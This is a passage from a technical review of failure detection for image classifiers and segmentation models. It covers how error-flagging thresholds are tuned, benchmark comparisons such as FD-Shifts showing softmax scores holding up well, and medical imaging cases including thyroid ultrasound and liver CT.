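- familiar images and examples of all nine threats.

Thresholds were best when chosen using examples of the threat the monitor would face. This is little help in practice, because a monitor exists largely to catch problems its builders didn't foresee, and if they had such examples, they could also train the classifier on them. Dang and colleagues conclude that published results may overstate how well monitors handle unexpected threats, because researchers often report a metric that needs no threshold or tune on data similar to the test data.

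Adding a broad collection of other threats didn't solve the problem. In one case the researchers examined closely, the mixed threats spread out the scores of both right and wrong predictions so much that no good threshold for the coming threat stood out. When no examples of the coming threat are available, the researchers recommend using familiar images alone. They also suggest trying a narrower set of threats that resemble the expected one.

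The result depends on which measure the threshold is tuned to optimize. Dang and colleagues first used F1, the harmonic mean of the monitor's precision and recall in rejecting errors. In 116 of 864 cases, this produced a threshold that rejected every prediction. This can happen when most of the tuning data are errors. If 90% of the predictions are wrong, rejecting all of them gives a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. They preferred the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts, which is zero if the monitor rejects everything.

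They also tested the common rule of setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions. It caught fewer errors than thresholds chosen by the geometric mean and did worse on both combined measures, whatever data they tuned it on. As expected, it also rejected fewer correct predictions. The researchers compared the options using statistical tests of which did better across 216 cases, so the results support the direction of the differences more than their practical size.

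Some newer tests don't require choosing a threshold. For example, the DS-F1 metric that Li, Sha and colleagues proposed in 2026 reports the best F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test data. A deployed system has to set its thresholds without seeing the test labels, so it will usually do worse.

### Guarantees that allow for a shift

If examples of the new conditions are scarce but not entirely absent, reweighting can help. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on laser-based object detection for vehicles, explains that the usual guarantees hold on average over the data used to set the threshold. Under covariate shift, one can restore them by giving each labelled example the weight

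$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which is how much more common such an input is after the shift than before. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labelled images are clear and 100 are blurred, but half the images in deployment will be blurred. Each clear image gets a weight of 0.56 and each blurred one a weight of 5. If the risk is 2% on clear images and 12% on blurred ones, and the system accepts both equally often, the estimated risk rises from 3% to 7%, the correct figure for the new conditions.

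Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The 100 blurred images now supply half of it, and by a standard approximation the 1,000 weighted images give only about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also notes that large weights can require more labelled data. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but generally biases it. In practice, the weights are themselves estimates, and errors in them weaken the guarantee.

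Reweighting can't help with kinds of input that are missing from the labelled data. For example, reweighting photographs of apes and bears can't show how often the system accepts meerkats. Separate thresholds for each condition, such as clear and blurred images, have a similar limitation, because the guarantee for a condition with few examples becomes uninformative.

Rabanser and Papernot treat a small validation set and a distribution shift as separate reasons for a selective classifier to fall short. More validation data, or a cautious statistical bound, addresses chance errors in the threshold. For a shift, they suggest detecting it, reweighting the data or adapting the classifier to the new inputs. A benchmark could distinguish the two problems by fixing the threshold and reporting the risk both on new images from the original distribution and on shifted images.

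### A checklist for a new benchmark

The table compares existing designs with what a benchmark would need in order to predict how a confidence score performs in use.

| What to include | FD-Shifts, by Jaeger and colleagues | Unknown detection, by Kim and colleagues | Full-spectrum setting, by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A main metric that suits any method and counts accuracy | yes | yes | **lacking** |
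| The classifier's errors as the target | yes | yes | **lacking** |
| Errors on familiar images | yes | yes | **lacking** |
| Corruptions and other covariate shifts | yes | **lacking** | present, but always as inputs to accept |
| Near and far new classes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adversarial attacks | **lacking** | **lacking** | **lacking** |
| New classes screened for overlap and artifacts | in part | yes | yes |
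| Several types of classifier | yes | **lacking** | yes |
| Repeated training runs | yes | yes | in part |
| All failure sources in one test | **lacking** | without covariate shift | **lacking** |
| Results for several mixes of inputs | **lacking** | **lacking** | **lacking** |
| Risk and coverage at a threshold fixed before the shift | one example | **lacking** | **lacking** |

Reporting results for several mixes would take little extra work. Once researchers have stored each test image's score and failure label, they can compute AURC or AUGRC for any mix by weighting the images, without training another network. They can also use the same files to set a threshold on familiar validation images and measure the risk after each shift. Published averages are not enough when the mix includes covariate shifts, because they don't show how errors on one set of images rank against correct predictions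 on another.

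## Which methods did best when all were tested together?

In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues presented results from FD-Shifts, the first benchmark to run scores from all four traditions on the same data. They tested 12 scores on convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer. They put each score through 23 tests: six with familiar images, six with a covariate shift and 11 with new classes. No method from the literature beat softmax scores across the whole range of tests.

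The table gives AURC × 1,000 for six of the scores on the convolutional networks. Lower is better, and bold marks the best of the six. "Softmax with dropout" is the highest average probability under Monte Carlo dropout.

| Test | Softmax baseline | Softmax with dropout | Maximum logit | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers, reserve | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar images | 62.3 | **52.6** | 90.2 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
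| iWildCam, other camera sites | 69.5 | **65.9** | 87.8 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
| CAMELYON-17, another hospital | 143 | 151 | 143 | **132** | 218 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 93.0 | **81.4** | 94.0 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as near new classes | 226 | 226 | **221** | 224 | 243 | 226 |
| CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as far new classes | 321 | 318 | **270** | 285 | 291 | 338 |
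| SVHN, with CIFAR-100 as far new classes | 55.8 | 54.9 | **53.0** | 56.0 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

On familiar iWildCam images, softmax with dropout had an error rate of 5.3% among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage, while ConfidNet had 14.3%. Most of the gap arises because ConfidNet was much worse at giving correct predictions higher confidence than wrong ones, with a failure AUROC of 70.8% against 90.2%. Accuracy explains little of it, since softmax with dropout classified 77.4% of the images correctly and ConfidNet 76.0%.

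Among the 12 scores, softmax with dropout ranked in the top three in 10 of the 12 tests without new classes, but in only 2 of the 11 tests with new classes. The maximum logit ranked ninth or worse in 11 of the 12 tests without new classes, but in the top four in 8 of the 11 with them.

This fits what the two scores measure, since only the maximum logit changes when an image from a new class lowers all the logits equally. However, the maximum logit's largest lead in the table, on Tiny ImageNet, may be exaggerated because FD-Shifts used the old resized copy of the dataset, which contains artificial noise.

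### Softmax with and without dropout

The conclusion that softmax did best depends on treating two scores as one baseline. On the convolutional networks, the plain softmax baseline did not rank first in any of the 23 tests. It still beat the specialized methods in most of the 12 tests without new classes: ConfidNet in 7, the Deep Gamblers reserve in 9 and the confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor in 11. Some of these wins were tiny, such as 175 to 176 against ConfidNet on unseen varieties in BREEDS.

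On the transformer, dropout improved AURC on five of the six familiar test sets but made it worse under all six covariate shifts. The largest change was on cancer slides from another hospital, where AURC × 1,000 rose from 62.5 to 304 as accuracy fell from 83.4% to 60.5%. Dropout may not be the only cause, since the researchers chose a learning rate for each method separately and the dropout version's was three times as high.

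On four of the five datasets with a covariate shift, the transformer did better with dropout on familiar images but better with plain softmax on shifted ones. Validation on familiar images may therefore not help in deciding whether to use dropout with a softmax score.

The tests with withheld classes are a poor guide to this choice. On iWildCam with 40% of its classes withheld, the convolutional network's AURC × 1,000 was 217 with plain softmax and 180 with dropout, although the failure AUROCs were almost identical (85.5% and 85.6%). New classes made up 45.0% of the test images for plain softmax but only 39.8% for dropout, probably because the researchers drew the withheld classes at random for each run. That difference alone lowers the best possible AURC × 1,000 from 121 to 92, which accounts for most of the gap.

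On SVHN, dropout had a worse AURC × 1,000 than plain softmax (164 against 132), even though its failure AUROC was slightly better.

### Where other scores won

The Mahalanobis distance, which Jaeger and colleagues tested only on the transformer, had the most uneven results. It ranked first of nine methods in 7 of the 11 tests with new classes, but last on 5 of the 6 familiar test sets. On SVHN with withheld digits, its AURC × 1,000 was 124, compared with 147 for the softmax baseline on nearly the same mix of images.

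The researchers describe this SVHN result as the only case in which an OOD method did best on near new classes. But in their figures, the Mahalanobis distance also ranked first when the CIFAR-100 classifier received CIFAR-10 images (219, against 226 for the next best score) and when the CIFAR-10 classifier received CIFAR-100 images (185 against 190). On the convolutional networks, the maximum logit tied for first in the second of these tests. OOD scores therefore did well on some near new classes as well as far ones, but not reliably. On withheld iWildCam classes, the Mahalanobis distance came last, with 360 against 267 for softmax.

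Each specialized method also ranked first in at least one test. The Deep Gamblers reserve had the lowest AURC × 1,000 on familiar cancer slides, at 4.08 against 10.1 for the softmax baseline. A paper that tested only on those slides could have reported a 60% reduction in AURC. On slides from another hospital, the reserve did worse than softmax, at 218 against 143. The confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor ranked first on familiar CIFAR-10 images, by 5.22 to 5.23, and last on corrupted ones.

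Training with the Deep Gamblers loss was more useful than the reserve that the loss was designed to produce. The trained models' softmax probabilities, averaged over dropout runs and used instead of the reserve, ranked first on three of the six familiar test sets and under three of the six covariate shifts. On the shifted cancer slides, however, they ranked eleventh of 12.

Changing the classifier often mattered more than changing the score. On familiar CIFAR-100 images, the 12 scores on the convolutional network had AURCs × 1,000 between 66.3 and 91.3, while the plain softmax baseline on the transformer had 14.2. Most of that improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 75.1% to 91.6%, while failure AUROC rose only from 87.4% to 90.3%. The transformer did better on every dataset except iWildCam. The researchers suspect that iWildCam's photographs differ too much from the ImageNet images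 the transformer was first trained on.

Jaeger and colleagues also measured the calibration of every score. On familiar iWildCam images, the transformer's Mahalanobis distance had a calibration error of 0.05, compared with 0.19 for softmax, although the distance had the worst AURC of the nine scores. The distance had an advantage in the calibration comparison, because they fitted Platt scaling to it but left the softmax probabilities uncorrected.

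### Can mutual information recognize new classes?

On the convolutional networks in FD-Shifts, mutual information did worse than expected entropy in 8 of the 11 tests with new classes, better in 2 and equally well in 1. These results do not support the idea that mutual information is the better score for new classes. When the CIFAR-10 classifier received house numbers, for example, the AURC × 1,000 was 453 with mutual information and 429 with expected entropy. Entropy scores in general had no consistent advantage over the highest average probability from the same dropout runs.

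A later benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), offers an explanation. It compared 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet and 19 on CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a range of plausible predictions for each image, as ensembles and dropout do, so the paper could split their total uncertainty into expected entropy and mutual information. It then calculated the rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

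Two scores that rank the images almost identically can't be good at different tasks. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for 11 of them on CIFAR-10.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so the network has less experience with them. Mucsányi and colleagues used disagreement among human annotators to estimate the unavoidable correlation, which was at most 0.45 under a related way of splitting the uncertainty. They found a much lower correlation, 0.15, between two separate methods, the Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary network's uncertainty.

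The Mahalanobis distance was also the best of the 18 methods at separating mildly corrupted images from clean ones, and its values were unrelated to annotator disagreement. But the researchers had tuned it on that same level of corruption, and it no longer led when the corruption was one level stronger.

### How rounding weakens the softmax baseline

When Jaeger and colleagues stored logits as 16-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones to save disk space, the softmax baseline ranked predictions much worse. Going back to 32 bits did not completely solve the problem.

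With two classes, the softmax probability of the predicted class is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

where $d$ is how far its logit exceeds the other one. When $d$ is large, $p_{\max}$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. By the standard rules for rounding, this happens when $d$ is above about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic, 17 in 32-bit and 37 in 64-bit. At 32 bits, a prediction with a lead of 18 and one with a lead of 30 therefore get the same score, although the second is more confident. The predicted labels stay the same, but the order of the most confident predictions is lost.

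Accurate networks suffer most because they produce the largest leads:

| Network and familiar test data | Predictions affected at 32 bits | Failure AUROC, 16 bits | Failure AUROC, 32 bits | Failure AUROC, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 69.30% | 85.85% | 94.90% |
| Transformer, BREEDS | 52.6% | 72.65% | 88.88% | 94.35% |
| Transformer, CAMELYON-17 | 14.5% | 88.59% | 96.42% | 96.42% |
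| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 91.98% | 93.73% | 93.73% |

The cancer slides show that ties do not always matter. If nearly all the tied predictions are right, losing their order has little effect on failure AUROC.

This rounding error can make a new method look better than softmax when it is worse. On CIFAR-10 with the transformer, the maximum logit had a failure AUROC of 92.8% and the Mahalanobis distance 90.4%. They would beat a softmax baseline computed at 32 bits by 7 and 5 percentage points, but both lose to one computed at 64 bits. Neither score uses the softmax function, so the rounding affects only the baseline.

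Caution is therefore warranted when a paper reports that a new score beats softmax on an accurate transformer but doesn't state the precision. This doesn't cast doubt on earlier claims in general, because the effect was small for convolutional networks at 32 bits. Jaeger and colleagues recommend an easy fix, converting the logits to 64 bits or applying temperature scaling before the softmax, which shrinks the new scores' leads over softmax. They used 64 bits for their own results.

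### How far to trust FD-Shifts

The networks were small even for their time. Jaeger and colleagues used VGG-13, a plain 13-layer network, for CIFAR, and they caution that their results don't represent the best convolutional networks. BREEDS had only two runs per method, so a difference such as 7.05 against 7.79 may be chance. Even the ten runs on the cancer slides may be too few to rule out chance.

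The choice of competitors also favoured softmax somewhat. The only methods tested from the OOD literature were the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis distance and the confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor. The researchers wanted to include OpenHybrid but could not reproduce its published results, even with the original code. They did not test the energy score, nearest-neighbour distance or deep ensembles.

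Every competitor was also a reimplementation, and the researchers checked each one against its original publication. Their version of Deep Gamblers did better than the original, and so did their version of DeVries and Taylor's method in all but one comparison. Two of the other checks leave some doubt:

- **Maximum logit.** On SVHN with withheld classes, it beat softmax by 0.3 percentage points of failure AUROC in FD-Shifts (94.3% to 94.0%). In the original publication, with a more elaborate training recipe, it won by 1.1 points (97.1% to 96.0%). FD-Shifts left out parts of that recipe to keep the comparison fair, so it may understate what the maximum logit can do with a better classifier.
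- **Mahalanobis distance.** In the check with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the new classes, its AUROC averaged 91.1% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The best run reached 95.2%, close to the published 95.5%. The original publication does not explain whether its figure came from one run or several.

ConfidNet's confidence network trained for 220 passes through the data on CIFAR but only eight on iWildCam, where it did very badly. Short training can't be the whole explanation, because the network had only four passes on the cancer slides and did well. Still, with so little training, the iWildCam result is weak evidence that ConfidNet could not learn that task.

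The exact rankings also depend on the metric. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the top three scores changed on five of the six familiar test sets.

### Has the result lasted?

Mucsányi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with five runs per method, and tested how well each method separated right predictions from wrong ones on familiar images. Most methods came within 0.014 of an ordinary network's failure AUROC, and newer methods did no better than deep ensembles or dropout. The test was generous to the newer methods because, when a method produced several plausible predictions, the researchers tried up to 14 ways of turning them into one score and reported the best.

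Two "evidential" methods, which train one network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, had clearly higher failure AUROCs than the others, but their classifiers were less accurate. When Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods by accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, which is essentially one minus AURC, this advantage disappeared and only a few methods beat the ordinary network.

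The same benchmark gives a reason not to rely heavily on CIFAR results. On ImageNet, failure AUROC stayed almost constant as corruption increased, even though accuracy fell below 25% at the highest level. On CIFAR-10, it fell along with accuracy. The order of the methods also differed between the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.5 or less on nine of 13 tasks. Many of the FD-Shifts tests use CIFAR, so their exact rankings may not carry over to larger problems.

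Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier extended FD-Shifts in November 2025. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13 networks, trained in three ways, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. They used CLIP to measure how far each set of new-class images lay from the training data, and sorted the sets into near, middle and far. They grouped the scores whose average ranks did not differ significantly from the best, rather than naming one winner.

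| Test | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | softmax baseline, GEN (a variant of entropy), learned confidence scores | softmax baseline, GEN |
| Near new classes | energy, maximum logit | no consistent leader |
| Middle new classes | energy, and scores that compare features with class averages or decision boundaries | error in reconstructing compressed features |
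| Far new classes | scores that compare features with class averages, decision boundaries or stored examples | scores based on the part of the features that the main patterns in the training data don't explain, among others |

The study confirms that softmax scores are a good choice for familiar errors and that other scores are better for new classes. It also finds that the best score for new classes depends on both the network and how different the classes are. This helps explain why the Mahalanobis distance came first in one FD-Shifts test and last in another.

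However, it is only a partial replication. It used the FD-Shifts protocol and much of the same data, did not include covariate shifts, and left dropout off at test time. One of its new-class datasets was the resized version of LSUN, whose artificial noise can make detection too easy. The statistical tests do not correct for the number of pairs compared, so some scores outside the leading groups may be just as good as those inside them.

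If the best score depends on the network, it may be possible to choose the score by inspecting the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this using eight measurements of "neural collapse", the tendency of a trained network to bunch each class's features around their average and to align its last layer with those averages. From these measurements they predicted a shortlist of about eight scores for each new network, without using unfamiliar images. They judged each shortlist by how far its best score fell short of the best of all 22 scores.

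With the rule learned on VGG-13 and applied to ResNet-18, this shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than with the best single fixed score. But much of the gain came from having eight scores to try instead of one. On new classes similar to the training classes, the average shortfall in AUGRC, on the paper's scale, was 2.08 for the fixed score, 1.46 for a random shortlist of the same size and 0.93 for the shortlist the rule predicted. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones. A user would also still have to choose one score from the list.

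On ImageNet, a version of the Mahalanobis distance that first rescales the features was most often the best score for detecting new classes. It was best in 34% of the comparisons, while the original version was best in 6%. For detecting errors under covariate shift, Shin and Kim found in 2026 that softmax still beat the OOD scores on ImageNet networks. Their own method keeps softmax and adds a second score.

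The clearest challenge to softmax under covariate shift comes from *Know When to Abstain*. It starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, which implies that the best rule accepts a prediction when

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{the prediction is right})}{p(x \mid \text{the prediction is wrong})} \ge \tau.$$

Among all rules that accept a given share of the right predictions, this one accepts the fewest wrong ones. Softmax would be just as good if it ranked inputs in the same order as this ratio, so any improvement must come from inputs it ranks in the wrong order. The paper reports that scores designed to approximate the ratio consistently beat existing ones under covariate shift, on image and language tasks, with ordinary classifiers and vision-language models. These results come from the paper that proposed the scores, as did the first results for ConfidNet and Deep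 Gamblers. An independent test across the full range of FD-Shifts would be more convincing.

### Vision-language models

The evidence for learned scores is stronger with models such as CLIP. Lafon and colleagues tested failure detection on 13 image datasets, using CLIP without any training on the classes. MCM, a softmax score designed for OOD detection with CLIP, did well only on datasets where CLIP was accurate. CLIP classified only 35.8% of the satellite images in EuroSAT correctly, and MCM's failure AUROC on that dataset was 64.1%, compared with 74.3% for BayesVLM, which estimates uncertainty in CLIP's embeddings. The learned scores, including ViLU, were more effective than MCM overall.

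Someone who applies CLIP to a new task may not know how accurate it will be. However, ViLU learns from labelled examples of right and wrong predictions, and those labels could also help improve the classifier. By the formula for AUGRC, an accuracy of 35.8% and a failure AUROC of 64.1% give 0.289. At that accuracy, a perfect ranking would lower AUGRC only to 0.206. Raising accuracy to 70% with the same failure AUROC would lower it to 0.120.

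Zeng and colleagues roughly follow this second route. They keep the softmax baseline as the confidence score and change how the model learns its class descriptions. Dong and colleagues instead look for a better score, and consider the maximum logit, energy, entropy and MCM as candidates for detecting CLIP's errors, so scores from different traditions are now being compared in this area too. But these tests of vision-language models concentrate on misclassified images from known classes. They don't yet compare the same scores on familiar images, covariate shifts and new classes, as FD-Shifts did for ordinary classifiers.

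Some researchers cite the earlier result too broadly. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* cites work from 2023 for the claim that the softmax baseline remains the best score across a wide range of datasets and architectures. FD-Shifts supports this claim for errors on known classes, if one can choose whether to use dropout, but its results for new classes suggest otherwise.

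## Do the findings hold in medical imaging and aviation?

Most of the tests that favour the softmax baseline use everyday photographs. FD-Shifts included only one medical task, which used cancer slides, and the results on it varied widely between training runs. Medicine is a harder setting because diseased and healthy tissue can look similar and a new scanner can change every image.

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine scores on six medical data sets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The scores were the softmax baseline, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles, ConfidNet, the Trust Score and four others. The researchers treated all the test images as familiar, although the colon test slides came from a different clinical centre than the training slides.

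No method consistently beat softmax. The researchers repeated the comparison on two other network designs, without the three methods that required too much computation to retrain, and got the same result. The Trust Score, which compares distances to the nearest classes, did especially badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes poorly.

Bernhardt and colleagues measured failure AUROC, because a metric that counts accuracy could make a more accurate classifier look better at detecting its errors. But failure AUROC doesn't capture the main benefit of ensembles, which is higher accuracy. On kidney cells, an ensemble of three networks raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2%. If both systems had a failure AUROC of 0.75, the ensemble would lower AUGRC from 0.113 to 0.105. A hospital choosing a whole system should therefore prefer the ensemble, if it has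 the computing power to run it.

### Adding realistic shifts

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, used AURC and added distribution shifts to four biomedical tasks. They corrupted images with blur, noise, distortion and changes in brightness. They also held back images from particular clinics or laboratory batches, or of particular disease subtypes, so that these appeared only in testing.

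The table gives AURC in percent, averaged over three training runs. "Gamblers softmax" is the softmax score, averaged over dropout runs, of a network trained with the Deep Gamblers loss.

| Test | Softmax baseline | Softmax with dropout | Gamblers softmax | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers, reserve | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, familiar | 15.3 | 14.9 | **14.4** | 15.1 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
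| Chest X-rays, other collections | 23.1 | **22.1** | 24.4 | 22.8 | 32.8 | 23.5 |
| Skin lesions, familiar | **0.544** | **0.544** | 0.611 | 0.581 | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| Skin lesions, other clinics | 0.799 | 0.799 | **0.787** | 0.806 | 1.32 | 0.882 |
| Skin lesions, unseen varieties | 49.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 51.1 | 46.8 | **45.5** |
| Cell microscopy, familiar | 13.3 | 12.6 | **7.46** | 21.9 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
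| Cell microscopy, other batches | 32.4 | **31.8** | 33.2 | 61.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 |
| Lung nodules, familiar | 6.69 | 5.80 | **3.97** | 5.77 | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| Lung nodules, unseen varieties | 12.1 | **11.5** | 12.9 | 15.7 | 15.0 | 20.2 |

Bungert and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats softmax across a realistic range of failures, and that none reliably prevents silent failures. In 13 tests, including those on corrupted images, ConfidNet beat plain softmax five times, the Deep Gamblers reserve four times and the method of DeVries and Taylor five times. The researchers also claim that these methods lose even in the settings they were designed for, which is an overstatement. The reserve, for example, beat softmax on familiar cells and familiar lung nodules.

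Dropout improved the softmax score in eight tests and worsened it in one. In the four skin tests, the results with and without dropout were identical to three digits, so they provide no evidence either way.

The Gamblers softmax shows the danger of choosing a method by its results on familiar data. It had the best familiar result of the nine scores on three of the four tasks, but it beat plain softmax in only three of the nine shifted tests. The better method could differ even between two versions of the same shift. DeVries and Taylor's score was the best on new images from one skin clinic but did poorly on those from another. On chest X-rays, dropout helped with brightened images and hurt with darkened ones.

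Distribution shift affected the results far more than the choice of score did. On skin lesions, the softmax baseline's AURC rose from about 0.5% on familiar images to 49% on unseen varieties. Guessing "benign" or "malignant" at random would give about 50%.

### Tracing a confident error

Bungert and colleagues built a tool, SF-Visuals, to find out why such errors occur. It compresses the network's features for each image to three numbers and plots each image as a point, so images with similar features tend to lie close together. It then groups the points of each class or clinic into nine clusters and displays the most central image in each cluster. Users can also click on any confident error to see the image.

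In one case, the network was trained on images from several skin clinics and then given images from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Some malignant lesions from the new clinic lay deep inside the benign cluster. They were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data, much like the benign ones. The network labelled them benign, and ConfidNet gave those predictions high confidence, so the errors were silent failures.

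The plot and the images make this explanation plausible, though the researchers did not test it by altering the lesions. If it is right, a better formula for the score would help little, because these lesions lie among the benign ones in feature space. Fixing this would require training images that include such lesions, or information from outside the image.

Most silent failures in that plot lay at the border between the classes, where a good confidence score should be low. Others may be due to the data. One confident error on familiar skin images lay so deep in the wrong cluster that the researchers suspected either a rare type of lesion or a wrong label.

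*FailCatcher* (2026), a software toolkit that accompanies a preprint by Steinmetz and colleagues, makes such comparisons easier to run on a larger scale. It covers ten scoring methods and eight medical image collections, three of which have test images from outside sources. It also computes failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC together.

### Moving a threshold to new data

A hospital has to set a threshold as well as choose a score. Sadib and colleagues tested what happens when the threshold stays fixed and the data change. They trained five networks to tell benign from malignant thyroid nodules on 5,000 ultrasound images, and sorted each image in two steps:

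1. If the networks disagreed too much, as measured by mutual information, the image went to a radiologist.
2. Otherwise the average probability of cancer decided. A low value led to a suggestion of no biopsy, a high value to a recommendation of biopsy, and anything between to a radiologist.

The researchers then applied the same networks and thresholds to 614 images from another collection. On these images, the AUROC for separating malignant from benign nodules fell from 0.938 to 0.787, and the calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

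The paper's abstract reports that radiologists would have to review 31% of images in the original collection and 84% in the new one. These figures come from different settings. The first belongs to a threshold meant to let 80% of images pass the disagreement check, and the second to a stricter one meant to let 50% pass. With the 80% setting on both, the results are:

| | Original collection | New collection |
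|---|---|---|
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Malignant nodules recommended for biopsy | 79.8% | 58.5% |
| Benign nodules recommended for biopsy | 10.4% | 22.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were for malignant nodules | 95.1% | 62.4% |

So the workload doubled instead of nearly tripling, but the advice on the remaining images became much less reliable. Part of the fall in the last row came from the mix of nodules rather than image quality. Malignant nodules made up 71.5% of the original collection and 38.4% of the new one. If the system had treated each class as before, this difference alone would have reduced the share of correct biopsy recommendations from 95% to about 83%. The rest of the fall, to 62%, came from the system treating the new images differently.

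No malignant nodule in the new collection received a suggestion of no biopsy, but this is weak evidence of safety because only six images received that suggestion.

The thresholds were also unstable within the original collection. Sadib and colleagues set them five times, each time on 400 images, and the probability below which the system suggested no biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38. Too few images had a low probability of cancer to determine this threshold precisely.

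Using mutual information made the task harder than necessary. On the original collection, its AURC was 0.045, compared with 0.031 for the ensemble's average softmax. Mutual information had no advantage on ordinary photographs either.

### When failure is a matter of degree

A segmentation network labels every point of a scan, for instance as "liver" or "not liver". Its outline is almost never exactly right, so the useful question is how wrong it is. The usual measure is the Dice score. For two regions $A$ and $B$,

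$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

where the bars stand for the size of a region. Identical regions score 1 and regions that do not overlap score 0. If two outlines each contain 100 points and share 90 of them, the Dice score is 0.9.

Using one minus the Dice score as the error avoids having to choose a score below which an outline counts as a failure. If a system accepts three scans with Dice scores of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, its selective risk is the average of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40, which is 0.16.

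The confidence score also needs to change, because a network produces a softmax probability for every point and the system needs one number per scan. A simple average can mislead. Suppose a network misses part of an organ, with a confidence of 0.5 on the 1% of points involved and 1 everywhere else. Its average confidence is 0.995. A good outline with slightly blurred edges, where confidence is 0.7 on 2% of points and 1 everywhere else, gets a lower average of 0.994.

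*Comparative benchmarking of failure detection methods in medical image segmentation* (2025), by Zenk and colleagues, found that this step from points to scans matters a great deal. The study tested failure detection under realistic shifts on five public collections of three-dimensional scans, and recommends judging methods by risk and coverage. The best score was the pairwise Dice score, which compares the outlines drawn by the members of an ensemble. With $M$ networks and $S_i$ for the outline from network $i$, it is the average over all pairs:

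$$g(x) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{Dice}(S_i, S_j).$$

Five networks make ten pairs. The score is close to 1 if all five draw nearly the same outline, and it falls if some include a lobe of the liver that others leave out. Computing it doesn't require a correct outline, and the large background around the organ does not dilute it. However, it cannot detect an error that every network makes in the same way.

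### A liver model in use

The strongest test of this idea on routine scans comes from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested a model that the hospital had already deployed, using one scan from each of 400 internal and 100 external patients, from 73 sites in all.

These scans had no correct outlines to compare with, so three readers graded the model's outlines from 1 to 5. A grade of 3 or less meant that at least 10% of the slices showing the liver needed editing, and the majority of readers decided whether an outline was a failure. The model failed on 13 internal scans and five external ones. It most often left out part of an enlarged left lobe, and also had trouble with multiple cysts or tumours and with swollen stomachs.

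Bennett and colleagues compared six scores. Softmax, softmax with temperature scaling, and energy use the deployed model's output. The other three compare the five networks that make up the model. Bennett and colleagues call these three "training-based" because they require training several networks. The hospital had done that anyway, so these scores took little extra work.

One of these scores, pairwise surface Dice, was new. It measures the share of points on two surfaces that lie within 2 millimetres of the other surface. Ordinary Dice can stay high when a boundary is wrong, since an outline that omits 3% of a liver but is otherwise perfect still scores 0.985.

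| Score | Failure AUROC, internal | Failure AUROC, external | Failures caught, of 18 | Good outlines flagged, of 482 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.64 | 0.60 | 9 | about 123 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.37 | 4 | about 96 |
| Ensemble variation | 0.78 | 0.97 | 15 | about 187 |
| Pairwise Dice | 0.91 | 1.00 | 16 | about 112 |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 0.97 | 1.00 | 18 | about 68 |

The training-based scores did significantly better as a group. With pairwise surface Dice, staff would have needed to check about 86 of the 500 scans to find all 18 failures. Softmax, which is hard to beat in classification, detected only half of them.

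The perfect detection rate is based on only 18 failures, so it is less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 suggests. Bennett and colleagues computed that interval by repeatedly resampling the test scans, but a method that catches every failure in the sample also catches every failure in every resample. A method that misses up to 15% of failures would still have at least a 5% chance of catching all 18. Detection rates also did not differ significantly among the three training-based scores.

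### Why failures are hard to collect

Setting a threshold requires examples of both good and bad outlines from the hospital where the model will run, but a good model produces few bad ones. At the failure rate on the internal test scans, just over 3%, the hospital would have to examine about 1,500 scans to find 50 failures. Bennett and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale, and an updated model may need a new threshold and therefore a new search for failures.

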